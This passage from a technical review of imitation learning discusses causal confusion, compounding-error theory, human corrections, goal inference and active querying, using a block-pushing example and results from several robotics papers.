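*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that identifies misleading inputs by setting the system's starting state, then hides them. It needs neither rewards nor further questions to the demonstrator. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. It was applied to balancing a pole on a cart and to a simulated reaching task, both far simpler than working from camera images in a kitchen.

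These methods are a partial answer to the third premise. They replace the designer's judgement with trial runs, questions or varied starting states, so the extra information still comes from outside the original demonstrations.

### Where new actions come from

When the red block is at (20, 20), the correct push is straight up, but none of the ten demonstrations shows a push in that direction. According to the fourth premise, no remedy supplies one.

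MimicGen is an obvious objection to this argument because it can recompute actions for new positions, but it can do so correctly only after someone has chosen the right object to measure them from. If an engineer moves the recorded push along with the block, the new push aims for (−40, 80), which is 40 units beyond the left wall. Measuring the end of the push from the corner gives the right answer, but the engineer has to know the goal already to choose the corner.

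A policy can also produce new behaviour by combining parts of what it has learned, as the egocentric MoveToRegion policies did. So the premise should refer only to actions that the policy can't produce this way, and nobody has a good way to tell in advance which these are.

The most important objection is that training data could become varied enough to cover almost everything. If demonstrations cover the whole workspace, a moved block no longer counts as an extreme shift. The fourth premise remains true of extreme shifts, but largely by definition, and its practical importance depends on how often a robot will meet one.

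Xing and colleagues offer some evidence that the gaps are still wide. They measured the variety of images in a dataset with this formula:

diversity = 1 / mean of exp(−t‖x − y‖²), over pairs of images

Here x and y are a network's feature vectors for the first images of two recordings, scaled to length 1, and t is 20 in the main comparison. The parts of Open X-Embodiment scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude below them.

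That sounds worse than it is, because the measure grows exponentially. If every pair in one dataset had a squared distance of 0.5 and every pair in another had 1, the scores would differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The measure also covers only how the scenes look at the start, not how varied the movements are. The ranking is still informative, and it is consistent with the trouble large policies have with new object categories.

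### Could the policy's own errors explain the failures?

A different explanation for the failures is that policies have learned the right rule but fail because of compounding error, the problem behind the T²ε bound. Three theoretical papers show when this error should be severe, and they appear to disagree mainly because they make different assumptions.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

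- In the easy regime, the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so enough data can bring the error down to zero.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, some error ε always remains, but the demonstrator occasionally visits every situation that the policy gets into.
- In the hard regime, some error also remains, and the policy reaches situations that the demonstrator never visited.

In the Goldilocks regime, the policy visits any situation at most C times as often as the demonstrator does. Its extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add. With ε = 0.001, T = 100, u = 1 and C = 5, the limit is 0.5, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound. With a simulator, the paper's algorithm, ALICE, can give more weight to the demonstrated situations that the policy visits most. This can lower the limit to about 0.1 without further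 help from the demonstrator, if the weights are accurate and the weighted error is also 0.001. In the hard regime, C is infinite, and only repeated access to the demonstrator avoids the quadratic bound.

They also found that popular benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 500 on CartPole, the same as the demonstrator, and 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the demonstrator's 3,554. Success on these benchmarks shows little about compounding error in harder tasks.

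The guarantee that Foster and colleagues prove for consistent demonstrators belongs to the easy regime. If Π is the set of candidate policies and includes the demonstrator's behaviour, cloning falls short of the demonstrator by at most about

R log|Π| / n

R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 and the formula doesn't depend on the task's length. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the formula gives 13.8/1,000, or about 0.014, before a constant factor. Asking the demonstrator for corrections provably can't improve on this in general, without further assumptions about the policies. When demonstrators vary their actions, the guarantee is weaker, and the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the task's length.

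The guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrator worked. The corner rule and the forward-and-left rule could both be in Π, and both match the demonstrator perfectly in that environment, so either would satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

Simchowitz and colleagues explain why Foster and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to continuous actions. A learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n samples, but Foster and colleagues' analysis in effect requires exact matches. In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, errors grow exponentially with the task's length when the learned policy is used, up to a ceiling. The growth factor is like 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, or about 130 for 100 steps.

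Their proof resembles the first premise. They construct two physical systems, each with its own demonstrator, and give the learner too little data to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well makes one system unstable, so the policy's small errors grow there.

This applies to every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, even one that also knows how the task is scored. It doesn't apply to policies that execute actions in chunks or vary their randomness with the situation, or when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. But if the physical system is unstable, no method can guarantee success from demonstrations alone.

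None of these theorems explains the failures on rearranged scenes, because all three papers compare the policy with the demonstrator in the same environment. GAIL provides a partial test of whether compounding error causes these failures, because it learns from its own mistakes in the simulator. In MAGICAL, it lost very little of its score when objects moved slightly but most of it on rearranged scenes. If compounding error were the main cause, training in the simulator should have prevented much more of that drop.

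GAIL trained its policy only in the original scene, so the policy never learned to recover in the new ones. Still, the first image in a rearranged scene is unlike anything the demonstrator encountered, even before the policy makes a mistake, and compounding errors then increase the mismatch.

### Corrections

When demonstrations and the usual remedies leave the intent unclear, a person can supply more information while the robot works. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. An operator takes over whenever the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns from these takeovers within hours.

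They tested this on a real robot arm that had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten attempts per plug. π0.5 had already trained on five hours of demonstrations of the task.

| Method | Human time added | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | None | 10.0% |
| π0.5 retrained with takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 2 hours | 20.0% |
| π0.5 with the correcting network | 2 hours | 53.3% |

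The correcting network succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts and the retrained policy in 6, so the advantage is probably real. But a correcting network can still learn the wrong rule. Its training target is the operator's action minus the policy's action. If it also receives the policy's action as an input, it can produce the subtracted part by copying that input, and then it has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples. On a simulated pad-placing task, this mistake cut success from 95.0% to 40.0%, below the uncorrected policy's 57.5%. Guo and colleagues treat it as a form of causal confusion, which they call a "standing hazard" of imitation learning.

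Their training method also pulls the adjustments towards zero wherever nobody has intervened. This keeps the network from interfering where the policy already works, but it means each correction mostly teaches the robot about similar situations.

A correction can help in situations beyond the one corrected if the model already understands the task. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers added the arm's position at the start and end of each human takeover to the next prompt. In a simulated task of attaching a camera to a tripod, success rose from 0% to 50% on test cases in which nobody had intervened. Failures of a given type often largely stopped after two or three takeovers. The model had to work out the reason for each correction from two positions and the images, which is closer to inferring intent than to copying a movement.

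### Inferring the goal and planning for it

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what the demonstrator wanted and leaves the movements to a planner. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Toyer and colleagues mention an earlier test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after the demonstrations. The goal of running forward still applied, although the old movements no longer worked.

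This addresses the fourth premise. If the robot knows that the block belongs in the top left corner, a planner can find the push from (20, 20) without a demonstration, given a model of how blocks move or a chance to practise. It does much less to address the first premise, because the ten demonstrations are optimal whether the goal is "top left corner" or "opposite corner". The robot could still settle on the wrong goal, and the planner would not correct it.

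People often avoid this ambiguity by showing what they want before showing how to get it. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* tested 70 infants aged 16 months, who tried to get a toy car that they could reach only with a rake. Some watched an adult use the rake. Others first saw the adult stretch towards the car and say "I can't get it". According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult showed the intention first. Each group had only 14 infants, but the result suggests that a demonstration can teach more when it starts with a few seconds of evidence about the goal.

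### Asking the demonstrator

Toyer and colleagues note that an imitation learner can't ask the demonstrator to clarify ambiguous demonstrations. They contrast this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a person work towards a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has a reason to find out more about it.

This is true of learning from a fixed set of recordings, but not of every imitation method. DAgger asks for the right action wherever the policy happens to go. De Haan and colleagues choose their questions more carefully, by looking for situations where the candidate policies disagree:

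D(x) = mean of D_KL( π_G(x) ‖ π_mix(x) ), over candidates G

π_G is one candidate and π_mix is the average of all the candidates. With the block in its usual place, the corner rule and the forward-and-left rule choose the same push, so D is 0 and asking the demonstrator would not distinguish them. With the block at (20, 20), each rule gives a different push probability 1. The average gives each push a probability of 0.5, so D is log 2, or about 0.69. One answer from the demonstrator would show which rule is correct.

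On MountainCar and the hopping robot, questions chosen this way led to better scores than DAgger with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar scores on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. The questions didn't help in the Atari games, which the researchers say is because agreeing with the demonstrator doesn't reliably lead to a good score.

A robot can ask a useful question only if its candidates include the relevant alternatives. The candidates here differ in which inputs they use. "Top left corner" and "opposite corner" both depend on the block's starting or current position, so a search over inputs may never produce both as separate candidates. The robot would then have no reason to ask which one the demonstrator meant.
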